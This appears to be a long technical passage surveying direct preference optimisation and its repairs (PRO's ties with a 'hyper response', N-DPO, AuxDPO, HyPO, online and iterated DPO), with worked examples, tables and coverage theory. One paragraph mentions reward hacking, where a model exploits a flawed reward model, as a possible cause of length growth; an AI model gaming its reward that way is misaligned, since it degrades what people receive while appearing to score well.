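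Ren and Sutherland applied the same idea to language models. Before DPO, they fine-tuned on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, which makes the rejected responses more likely and so weakens the squeezing. At first this made the model slightly worse, and ChatGPT preferred its answers to the ordinary model's only 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Both models were trained with DPO on the same preference pairs, so the improvement can't come from better coverage.

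The most telling evidence comes from Razin and colleagues, who repeated the refusal experiment with only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The models' refusal rates rose, and by more than with a supervised term on the full data. Fewer comparisons mean a larger null space and more optimal policies, so the models should have done worse if the number of optima determined the harm. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals.

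Changing the loss can also alter the path training takes without making the optimum unique. Asadi and colleagues showed that the DPO loss is also consistent with a KL penalty covering only the compared responses, which can push those responses' probabilities down. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) extend this result to other divergences and choose one for which it no longer forces those probabilities to fall. Their choice replaces $\log \rho$ in the DPO margin with $(\log \rho)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability.

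A loser at a tenth of its reference probability then adds $23\beta$ to the margin, compared with $2.3\beta$ under DPO, so the loss flattens out after a much smaller change in probability. On the Reddit summaries, Pipano and colleagues found less displacement than with DPO, and the quality was competitive. But the new loss still goes to zero as the loser's probability does, whatever positive probability the winner has. With one pair, it therefore doesn't determine the winner's probability any more than DPO does, and the improvement must come from where training stops.

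## Proximalised preference optimisation: restoring the full regulariser

Several of the repairs so far add a component to the DPO loss, such as a supervised term or a penalty on the pair's total probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, argue that DPO already contains a term that could serve the same purpose, but that its usual form evaluates this term on too few pairs. They call the problem likelihood underdetermination, because the loss determines the relative likelihoods of responses but not their absolute likelihoods. Their method, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), evaluates the term more fully.

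### Splitting the DPO loss

Suppose two responses $y$ and $y'$ come independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, and raters prefer $y$ with probability $q$. If $m$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$, the expected DPO loss on this pair is $-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$. Since $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, this equals

$$-\big(q - \tfrac12\big)\,m + T(m), \qquad T(m) = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

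Only the part with $q$ depends on the raters. $T(m)$ is the loss on a tied comparison, which counts as half a win for each response. $T(m)$ is smallest at $m = 0$, where the two responses have the same odds as under the reference policy.

The margin is a difference between two implicit rewards, $\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')$, and both responses come from the same distribution. Averaging over pairs therefore turns the part with $q$ into an average over single responses, by the same symmetry that Azar and colleagues used for IPO:

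$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(p(y) - \tfrac12\big)\,\hat r(y)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[T\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big)\Big],$$

where $p(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$. The label term raises responses that win more than half the time and lowers the rest. The regulariser needs no labels and pulls every margin towards zero.

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely to be sampled. If a response has an even chance against itself, their average win rates are 30%, 50% and 70%. The label term pushes C up and A down equally and does nothing to B.

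Because the label term uses only one number per response, a developer can replace the win rate with a rater's approval or a numerical score. Guo and colleagues use this to build versions of PRO for pairwise, binary and scalar feedback.

### The regulariser on every pair

A developer has to estimate the label term from labelled responses, but can compute the regulariser without labels. The ordinary DPO loss still evaluates the regulariser only on the pairs that raters compared. In the example where a beats b in three of four comparisons and nobody compares c, the loss per label is $-\tfrac14 m_{ab} + T(m_{ab})$, and neither term involves c.

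Now suppose the regulariser covers every pair of possible responses, while the label term still comes from the data. At the optimum, each response satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) - \tfrac12\Big] = s(y),$$

where $s(y)$ is the labels' estimate of $p(y) - \tfrac12$, and is zero for a response that never appeared. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict for $y$, minus one half. It rises strictly with $\hat r(y)$, so responses with equal $s$ must have equal implicit rewards.

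This implies, as Guo and colleagues prove, that all unseen responses have the same ratio $C$ of new probability to reference probability. The ratio is higher for responses that won more than half the time and lower for those that won less than half.

With a single labelled pair, this rules out an optimum at which both responses have become less likely. The ratios average to one when weighted by the reference policy, because the new probabilities sum to one. The winner has the highest ratio, so its probability must have risen, and the loser has the lowest, so its probability must have fallen. Training can still pass through policies where both have lost probability, but the loss now depends on whether this has happened.

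### One item for everything unseen

Nobody can evaluate $T$ on every pair when a prompt has $10^{470}$ possible responses. Guo and colleagues therefore treat all unseen responses to a prompt as one item, the hyper response $H$. Its probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over,

$$\pi(H) = 1 - \sum_{y \text{ labelled}} \pi(y),$$

and its reference probability follows in the same way. If all unseen responses share the ratio $C$, then the lump has that ratio too, so a prompt with one labelled pair has only three items to consider.

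This smaller loss may not have a minimum. The slope of $T$ never exceeds one half, so a strong enough label term can keep lowering the loss as the margin grows to infinity. An optimum exists only if the regulariser eventually grows faster than the label term falls, in every direction except an equal shift of all implicit rewards. PRO controls this with a weight $\alpha$ on the regulariser.

Consider a response that raters approved, and suppose it contributes $-\tfrac12\hat r$ to the label term and is tied only with the lump, whose implicit reward stays at zero. The best $\hat r$ then satisfies

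$$\sigma(\hat r) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the solution is $\hat r = \log 3$. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, no finite solution exists. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't help, because $\beta$ only converts implicit rewards into probabilities. With $\hat r = \log 3$, the response becomes three times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 59,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Ties with the lump

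For a preference pair, PRO amounts to ordinary DPO with two extra comparisons, both ties:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \omega\Big[T(\hat r_w - \hat r_H) + T(\hat r_l - \hat r_H)\Big],$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of each tie relative to the label. (Guo and colleagues print their version without its leading minus sign.)

In the comparison graph, the ties connect the lump to both labelled responses. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so Ford's condition holds even if the winner never lost a real comparison. The two extra terms therefore fix the pair's absolute level and keep its margin finite.

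In the example with a, b and c, the lump contains only c. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the unique optimum depends on how many ties one adds to the four labels:

| Ties with c for each of a and b | Probabilities of a, b, c | Odds of a over b |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many optima | 3.0 |
| Almost none (weight near zero) | 0.52, 0.17, 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 | 2.6 |
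| 4 | 0.45, 0.23, 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 | 1.2 |

With four ties for each response, all three pairs have equal weight, and c ends at 0.96 times its reference probability. However, a is only twice as likely as b, although the odds in the labels are three to one. c cannot be level with both a and b when a and b differ, so the optimum is a compromise. In the earlier example, where real labels tied b with c and left a and c uncompared, this conflict did not arise and the odds stayed at three to one.

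As the weight of the ties shrinks, the optimum approaches (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). Gradient descent on the plain DPO loss takes a tabular policy to the same point if it starts at the reference. In this example, a very light regulariser would therefore leave the result of tabular training from the reference unchanged, but would make that result independent of the starting point.

Ties also limit the effect of a single preference label. If a beats b once and each ties once with c, the optimal probabilities of a, b and c are 0.59, 0.13 and 0.28, whereas plain DPO would drive b's probability to zero.

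### An older remedy from ranking

Statisticians have used almost the same device to rank items when comparisons don't link all of them. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes software that adds wins and losses between each real item and a "ghost" item of fixed worth. By default, each item gets half a win and half a loss against the ghost, which is equivalent to one tie.

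One of their examples is the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so maximum likelihood would send their scores to minus infinity. Hunter had left them out of his analysis. With the ghost item, every driver gets a finite score.

Turner and colleagues interpret the extra comparisons as a Bayesian prior that all items have equal worth. The software adds them even when the data are already connected, because pulling the estimates together typically reduces both their bias and their variance. This is a reason to include some ties even if the optimum would be unique without them.

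The resemblance to PRO is even closer in practice, because Guo and colleagues set the lump's implicit reward to zero in every run they report, which makes the lump an item of fixed worth. This approximation is very good for long responses. If the labelled responses have probabilities around $10^{-40}$, the lump has a probability of almost exactly one under both policies, so the logarithm of its ratio is almost exactly zero. The approximation is rougher for a toy example, where, with four ties each, a, b and c end at 0.47, 0.24 and 0.29.

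With the lump's implicit reward fixed at zero, each tie pulls one response's implicit reward toward zero. If both implicit rewards in a pair have fallen to $-5$, the DPO margin is still zero, but each tie pulls its response back up at 99% of maximum strength. NCA also constrains each response separately, but it sends the loser's probability to zero. With one tie per response and $\beta = 1$, PRO leaves the loser at 47% of its reference probability and multiplies the winner's by 2.1.

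More data affects the two uses differently. In Turner and colleagues' small example with five rankings, the ghost item changed some estimates considerably, but its influence becomes weak with many rankings. In a typical preference dataset, a response only ever gets one label. With equal weights, two of the three comparisons in each of PRO's loss terms are invented, and collecting more pairs doesn't change that proportion. Real labels can outweigh the ties only through the network's shared parameters, when many pairs support the same change.

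### Do ties cost performance?

Ties between real responses give some indirect evidence. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added nearly equal pairs to DPO's training data for translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

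Adding the tied pairs kept the trained model closer to the reference policy but made it worse at the task at nearly every level of KL divergence. The effect on KL divergence was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties, compared with about one in eight in summarisation.

This is less damaging to PRO than it sounds. Plain DPO still treated the slightly better response in each tied pair as an outright winner, so it aimed for an infinite margin on pairs that barely differed. Chen and colleagues also tried two classical models that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, the loss on a tie is, up to a constant,

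$$-\log\sigma(m - \log 3) - \log\sigma(-m - \log 3)$$

with their settings. Apart from its scale and the shift by $\log 3$, this has the same form as $T(m)$, and it too is smallest at a margin of zero. With either model, adding ties still kept the policy closer to the reference, and the loss of performance disappeared. The way a loss handles ties therefore matters a good deal. These were ties that an automatic metric had found, though, and the quality of a lump of unseen responses is something nobody has measured.

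### PRO in training

Guo and colleagues tested PRO by training Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They report that PRO consistently beat existing methods with pairwise, binary and scalar feedback.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports likelihood displacement on Anthropic-HH in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M, so this dataset is a sensible place to look for the problem.

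On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model scored 20.21% with PRO and 18.36% with DPO. This gain of 1.85 points is about the same size as the one Im and colleagues obtained with N-DPO on another Mistral model. Their standard errors for such scores are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the gain is probably more than noise in the judging. It is still modest, and the comparison doesn't isolate its cause, since a tie also slows every movement away from the reference.

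A harder test of the binary version used only 1% of the desired responses. Nearly all the labels then push probabilities down, and there are far too few good responses to pair with the bad ones. A loss without a floor could keep lowering the probabilities of undesired responses indefinitely. With a large enough $\alpha$, PRO has a finite target for each of them, so the existence condition matters more here than it does for pairs. For the binary results on Anthropic-HH, Guo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the test set, which favours their method.

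The experiments also complicate the explanation that motivated PRO. Guo and colleagues trace some of the odd behaviour of trained models to contrastive losses, and liken it to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed reward model. Longer answers would be a natural example, but they found that answers also grew longer under Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable and doesn't contrast pairs of responses.

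Contrast within pairs therefore can't be the whole cause of length growth. Bias in the data is an obvious alternative, since Rafailov and colleagues found that implicit rewards correlated with length in their summarisation models. Such a bias would affect almost any loss, and a tie with the lump would weaken it only by weakening everything the model learns from the labels.

### A rival repair

Im and colleagues start from nearly the same diagnosis, but their method, N-DPO, holds the pair's total length-adjusted probability near its reference value instead of adding ties. Their example also has three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. B beats A, and C never appears.

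Holding the total probability of A and B at 0.7 keeps C at 0.3 but doesn't limit the margin between A and B, so without the adjustment for length the probabilities would approach (0, 0.7, 0.3). PRO with one tie each and $\beta = 1$ gives (0.17, 0.57, 0.27). C loses a little probability, but A keeps some, which seems wiser after a single label.

To adjust for length, the N-DPO penalty replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and holds the sum of these means fixed. Two 100-token responses with means of 0.5 and 0.4 could therefore move to 0.85 and 0.05 without any penalty, since the sum is still 0.9. The winner would then be about $10^{23}$ times as likely as before. The penalty prevents both responses from falling together, but it doesn't conserve probability in the ordinary sense.

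In an ablation, Im and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the length adjustment, and AlpacaEval scores were lower, so the penalty does contribute something. It did less for SimPO, a related method that uses no reference policy:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | With penalty | Benchmark change, SimPO | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.3 | 26.1 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.7 | 25.5 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
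| OLMo-7B-SFT | 5.2 | 8.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

The benchmark columns give the average change, in points, from the model before preference training. The penalty improved one measure and worsened the other for Llama and OLMo, and made little difference for Mistral. N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, so the benefit of anchoring a pair's probability seems to depend on the loss it is combined with. Im and colleagues didn't compare their method with PRO.

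### Inside the lump

Replacing all unseen responses with one item saves computation but loses most of what the theorem guarantees. The full regulariser would force every unseen response to have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability, whereas the single item constrains only their total probability. If c were two responses, c₁ and c₂, PRO with four ties would give them a total probability of 0.32, and the loss would be the same whether that was split equally or all went to c₂.

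For a prompt with $N$ possible responses and one compared pair with labels favouring each response, DPO leaves a tabular policy $N-2$ degrees of freedom, and PRO leaves it $N-3$. For long responses, a policy could put almost all its probability on a single string of gibberish and still reach PRO's lowest loss, provided the two labelled responses had the right tiny probabilities.

No one would expect a real network to end up there, but this means PRO's practical benefit must come largely from shared parameters. Keeping the labelled responses near their reference probabilities limits how far the network can move, which indirectly protects similar unlabelled responses. The uniqueness theorem for the full regulariser doesn't establish how well this works.

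Since the regulariser needs no ratings, a developer could approximate it more closely by sampling extra responses from the reference policy and adding ties between them and the labelled pair. This would determine each sampled response's probability individually, but would require generating and scoring more text.

Even the full regulariser would not show how good a response is if raters never saw it. Such a response has $s(y) = 0$ because the data contain nothing about it, and the loss treats it as if it had won exactly half its comparisons. In the example with four ties, the fitted policy implies that c would beat b 58% of the time and a 42% of the time. If c is a dangerous answer, or the best one available, both figures are wrong, and correcting them requires a rater to compare c with another response.

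## Unique optima that depend on the model and on what was compared

PRO makes the optimum unique by adding invented ties. Shared parameters can make it unique without them, because fitting a label on two responses then also changes the scores of other responses.

The simplest case is a log-linear policy, which describes each response by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and gives each feature one weight:

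$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(y)}.$$

The margin is $\beta\,\theta \cdot \big(\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)\big)$, so DPO is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this reduction to compare DPO with RLHF. If $x_i$ is the feature difference in pair $i$ and $m_i$ is its margin, the Hessian of the loss is $\beta^2 \sum_i \sigma'(m_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$. The loss is strictly convex when the differences span the parameter space, because any change to the weights then alters at least one margin. With 1,000 features, 1,000 pairs with linearly independent differences are enough, whether the policy can give a thousand responses or $10^{470}$.

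A tabular policy is the special case in which every response has its own feature. The feature differences are then the rows of the comparison matrix, and the condition reduces to the comparison graph being connected.

A finite optimum also requires a version of Ford's condition, that any change in the weights lowers at least one winner's score relative to its loser's. With shared features, the conflicting labels can come from different pairs. If the longer answer wins in one pair and the shorter answer wins in another, and the answers differ in nothing else, the two labels keep the weight on length finite. But there must be more labels than features, because if there are only as many independent differences as features, some choice of weights satisfies every label and the margins grow without limit.

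### Two features and a hundred answers

Suppose an answer contains zero to nine correct facts and zero to nine digressions, which makes 100 possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1%, and $\beta = 1$. Raters compare a one-fact answer with an empty one four times and prefer the one-fact answer three times. They also compare the empty answer with a one-digression answer three times and prefer the empty one twice.

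The two feature differences, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, span the plane. The only optimum gives each fact a weight of $\log 3$ and each digression a weight of $-\log 2$.

A tabular policy would still have 97 free parameters, but the log-linear policy has none. It moves nearly all its probability to answers that nobody compared. The probability of the answer with nine facts and no digressions rises from 1% to 33%, while the total probability of the three compared answers falls from 3% to less than 0.01%.

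This depends entirely on the assumption that every fact is worth the same. Even if raters would lose patience after the third fact, the same seven labels would produce the same policy. The labels determine two weights, and the model uses those to calculate 100 probabilities. The extrapolation can also be very inaccurate. The weight on facts has a standard error of 1.15, so the nine-fact answer's estimated lead of 9.9 over the empty one has a standard error of 10.4.

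*The Importance of Online Data* has an even smaller example, with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Raters compare only the first two. Their difference doesn't span the plane, but the missing direction, $(1,1)$, raises all three scores equally and so has no effect on the policy. The spanning condition therefore only has to cover changes that affect the policy. If the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, DPO correctly makes both compared responses less likely and the third one more likely. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.)

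The paper also simulated 100 responses with 16 features and 10,000 labels on pairs from the first 50 responses. The preferred responses lost probability, and the best response, which never appeared in a pair, gained it. Without shared features, probability also moved to uncompared responses, but it could go to bad ones rather than the best. A fall in the preferred responses' likelihood can therefore be desirable, provided the features extrapolate correctly.

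In a neural network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters takes the place of the feature difference. These gradients change during training and the loss can have several minima, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, simply assume a unique one. They then ask which pairs a developer should pay raters to label. With $n$ labels, they bound the shortfall in the RLHF objective by a constant times

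$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared pairs differ in each direction, $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its inverse on the identifiable directions, and $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy. Labels are therefore most useful on pairs that differ in directions that strongly affect the final policy. In simulations, choosing pairs by this criterion beat choosing them at random, and choosing responses in proportion to their reference probability did poorly. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half of the 160,800 available pairs had a higher win rate when that half was chosen using the criterion.

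### A unique optimum that makes the policy worse

That analysis assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true rewards. If none does, the model is misspecified. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how badly DPO can behave in that case, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and exact optimisation.

Their example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. Since $a_2$ is the best response, a good policy has a negative $\theta$.

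Each kind of comparison pulls $\theta$ towards a different value:

| Pair | True reward gap | Policy's margin | Value of $\beta\theta$ that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ over $a_2$ | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |
| $a_1$ over $a_3$ | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |
| $a_2$ over $a_3$ | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |

One number can't take three values, so DPO settles on a compromise in which pairs with more labels count for more. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

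| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Each pair equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| 90% $a_1$ with $a_3$, 5% each other pair | 0.60 | 0.54, 0.16, 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| 90% $a_2$ with $a_3$, 5% each other pair | −1.55 | 0.04, 0.80, 0.17 | 2.63 | 2.13 |
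| Best policy of this form | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the third row, the best response loses half its probability and the policy ends up worse than before training. Every label in that row is sound, and the loss has only one minimum. A tabular policy would reach the true optimum from any of these mixtures.

DPO does worse than the reference only when the dataset is lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ have to make up more than about 65% of the total. Drawing both responses independently from the reference policy gives the result in the second row, which is an improvement but not the best available.

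### The geometry and a repair

We can treat the three rewards as the coordinates of a point. If we ignore constants added to all three, the implicit rewards available to the policy form a line in the direction $(1, -1, 0)$. DPO projects the true rewards onto this line, measuring distance by the KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. Changing the weights moves the projection unless the true rewards already lie on the line.

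RLHF with the correct reward selects a point on the line by a different rule that doesn't involve comparison counts. In the example, it gives $\theta \approx -1/(2\beta)$ for large $\beta$. Some changes to the reward don't affect this result. For example, the same amount can be added to the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$, because near the reference, changing $\theta$ only moves probability between those two.

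The proposed repair, AuxDPO, uses this freedom. It gives every response in the data an extra adjustable number, adds the difference between these numbers to the margin, and penalises adjustments that would change the RLHF policy. In the example, the allowed adjustments are those that give $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same number. Setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ and raising both by 1.5 relative to $a_3$ matches all three reward gaps exactly, so the optimum no longer depends on how often each pair was compared.

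The repair is exact only close to the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$ it gives $\theta = -0.5$, halfway to the best value. The extra numbers also bring back some non-uniqueness. If raters compared only $a_1$ with $a_3$, DPO would have a unique, bad optimum at $\theta = 1$, whereas under AuxDPO any $\theta$ would fit, because the extra numbers could make up the difference.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, after training on general preference data or on pairs made from the benchmark's own questions:

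| Method | Trained on general preferences | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but the argument about a line in three dimensions may not explain them. A language model has many more parameters than training responses, so the gradients for those responses are probably linearly independent. Near the reference, the policy could then match any set of margins on the training pairs, and only an adjustment of zero would avoid the penalty completely. AuxDPO's benefit would have to come from the penalty being soft, or from some effect on training that the theory leaves out.

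Large networks can still have a version of this problem, because early stopping and weight decay also limit which policies training can reach. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that under such limits DPO and RLHF can have different optima even when RLHF uses the correct reward. In a test with three responses, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two solutions matched when the penalty was zero and moved apart as it grew.

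Whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which model is too weak. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too weak. They found the same pattern in experiments with a 774-million-parameter model. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

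In the example with $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, repeatedly drawing pairs from the current policy and retraining until nothing changes leads to $\theta \approx -0.87$, which is almost as good as the best policy. But fresh comparisons don't always help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO gains nothing over offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF.

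### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

A bigger policy can't remove every mismatch between the policy and the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates what a policy can express from whether any scores could represent the preferences. If no scores can, even a tabular policy has an optimum that depends on which responses raters saw.

Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. If the sample contains all three equally often, the average win rates that IPO uses as rewards are 53% for X, 63% for Y and 33% for Z. Y comes first, although raters prefer X to Y. X comes first only if Z makes up less than a ninth of the sample.

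In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution puts a response like X first for all possible preferences. For any particular set of preferences with such a winner, some distribution puts it first, but choosing that distribution requires knowing a good deal about the preferences. There are also consistent rankings that IPO can't reproduce in full under any sampling that covers every response.

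These reversals can't happen if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a response's win rate never falls when it faces a lower-ranked opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. Sampling still affects the size of IPO's gaps. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, C's win rate exceeds B's by 0.15 if every opponent is A, and by 0.23 if every opponent is C. The gap is smaller against A because both responses usually beat a weak opponent, so their win rates are closer together. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps between the leading ones, which makes the policy less varied.

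### When the policy supplies the next round of data

Developers often repeat preference training, using responses from the latest policy. Chen and colleagues model this as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{p_t(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_t(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against a mixture of opponents. A share $\lambda$ of the opponents comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The number $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, from a fixed reference at 0 to a complete replacement each round at 1.

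Small preferences can build up over many rounds. Suppose one response beats another 60% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. Their average win rates differ by 0.1 under any sampling distribution, so each round adds 1 to the log-odds relative to the reference. If the reference is fixed and gives both responses equal probability, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 in every round. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the odds reach about 22,000 to 1 after ten rounds and keep growing. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they level off at about 22,000 to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a strict form of strongly transitive preferences, completely replacing the reference each round always ends with all the probability on one response.

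Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. Consider three responses in a rock–paper–scissors cycle, where each beats the next 90% of the time, the reference is fixed and uniform, and all opponents are drawn from the current policy. The uniform policy is a fixed point, but for $\beta$ below about 0.23 it is unstable, and nearby policies oscillate around it. At $\beta = 0.1$, drawing at least 57% of opponents from a fixed uniform source makes the fixed point stable again. The paper's more general theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy once that share exceeds 71%.

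Chen and colleagues ran these equations on preferences built from HelpSteer ratings, with four responses per prompt. They found 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. As $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, oscillations grew in the cyclic cases and concentration grew in the strongly transitive ones. The cycles arise partly because the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. They also solved each round exactly instead of training a language model, so the results show what the objective favours over many rounds. A real training run might stop well before that.

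Fresh data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when preferences do follow scores and the target stays fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies log-linear policies that can represent the ideal policy. Once each batch is large enough, every round of DPO brings the policy closer to the ideal, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case for a method that uses only responses from the initial policy. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. This doesn't contradict the results on collapse, because DPO here keeps the original reference in every round.

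### What coverage guarantees

Coverage theory describes how well accuracy on the compared responses carries over to the responses a policy will give. *The Importance of Online Data* measures this with the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, assuming the data came from the reference policy. If a policy gives some response 50 times as often as the reference does, an error on that response can matter 50 times as much under the policy as it did in the data.

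For DPO, the paper's guarantee assumes global coverage, a limit $C$ on this ratio for every policy in the class. If the implicit reward's mean squared error on the data is $\varepsilon$, the shortfall in the RLHF objective is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For language models, $C$ can be extremely large. If the class includes a policy that always gives a response whose reference probability is $10^{-40}$, $C$ is at least $10^{40}$.

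Online RLHF needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, a weaker requirement than DPO's but still hard to meet. This is enough because developers normally keep the reward model's output within some range, say from $-R$ to $R$. In the closed-form solution, $e^{r/\beta}$ is then at most $e^{R/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least $e^{-R/\beta}$, so no response can become more than $e^{2R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference, and the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R = 1$, the largest possible increase is a factor of 7.4 at $\beta = 1$, but about 500 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

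Using features relaxes both requirements. In the example with facts and digressions, seven labels on three answers cover every direction in feature space, although the other 97 answers never appear. But even for log-linear policies, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* finds that DPO's bound requires coverage of all policies, while RLHF's requires coverage of only one. It attributes the difference to DPO having no measure of uncertainty.

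*The Importance of Online Data* proposes hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds RLHF's KL penalty to DPO. HyPO estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from responses sampled from the current policy during training, so it needs neither labels nor a reward model for this step.

| Model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
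| | KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 28.4% | 30.7% |

HyPO improved on DPO in each case, but on summaries it still fell short of PPO. This may be partly because the new samples show only how far the policy has moved, not whether the move was good. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes another DPO-like method, PEPO, and proves that it avoids over-optimisation. PEPO produces a policy that one can sample from but not write as a single network, and the paper leaves open whether an ordinary parametric policy could have the same guarantee.

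### Full coverage with a restricted policy

In the example with $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the reference gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. Global coverage therefore holds with $C = 3$, which is about as good as it could be, but DPO can still make the policy worse. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best policy.

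This is compatible with the guarantee in *The Importance of Online Data*, which also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data. That assumption fails in the example, where the mean squared error over the three responses is at least 0.5 for every $\theta$ and every added constant. Coverage limits how much an error on the data can grow in the policy, but it doesn't make the error on the data small.

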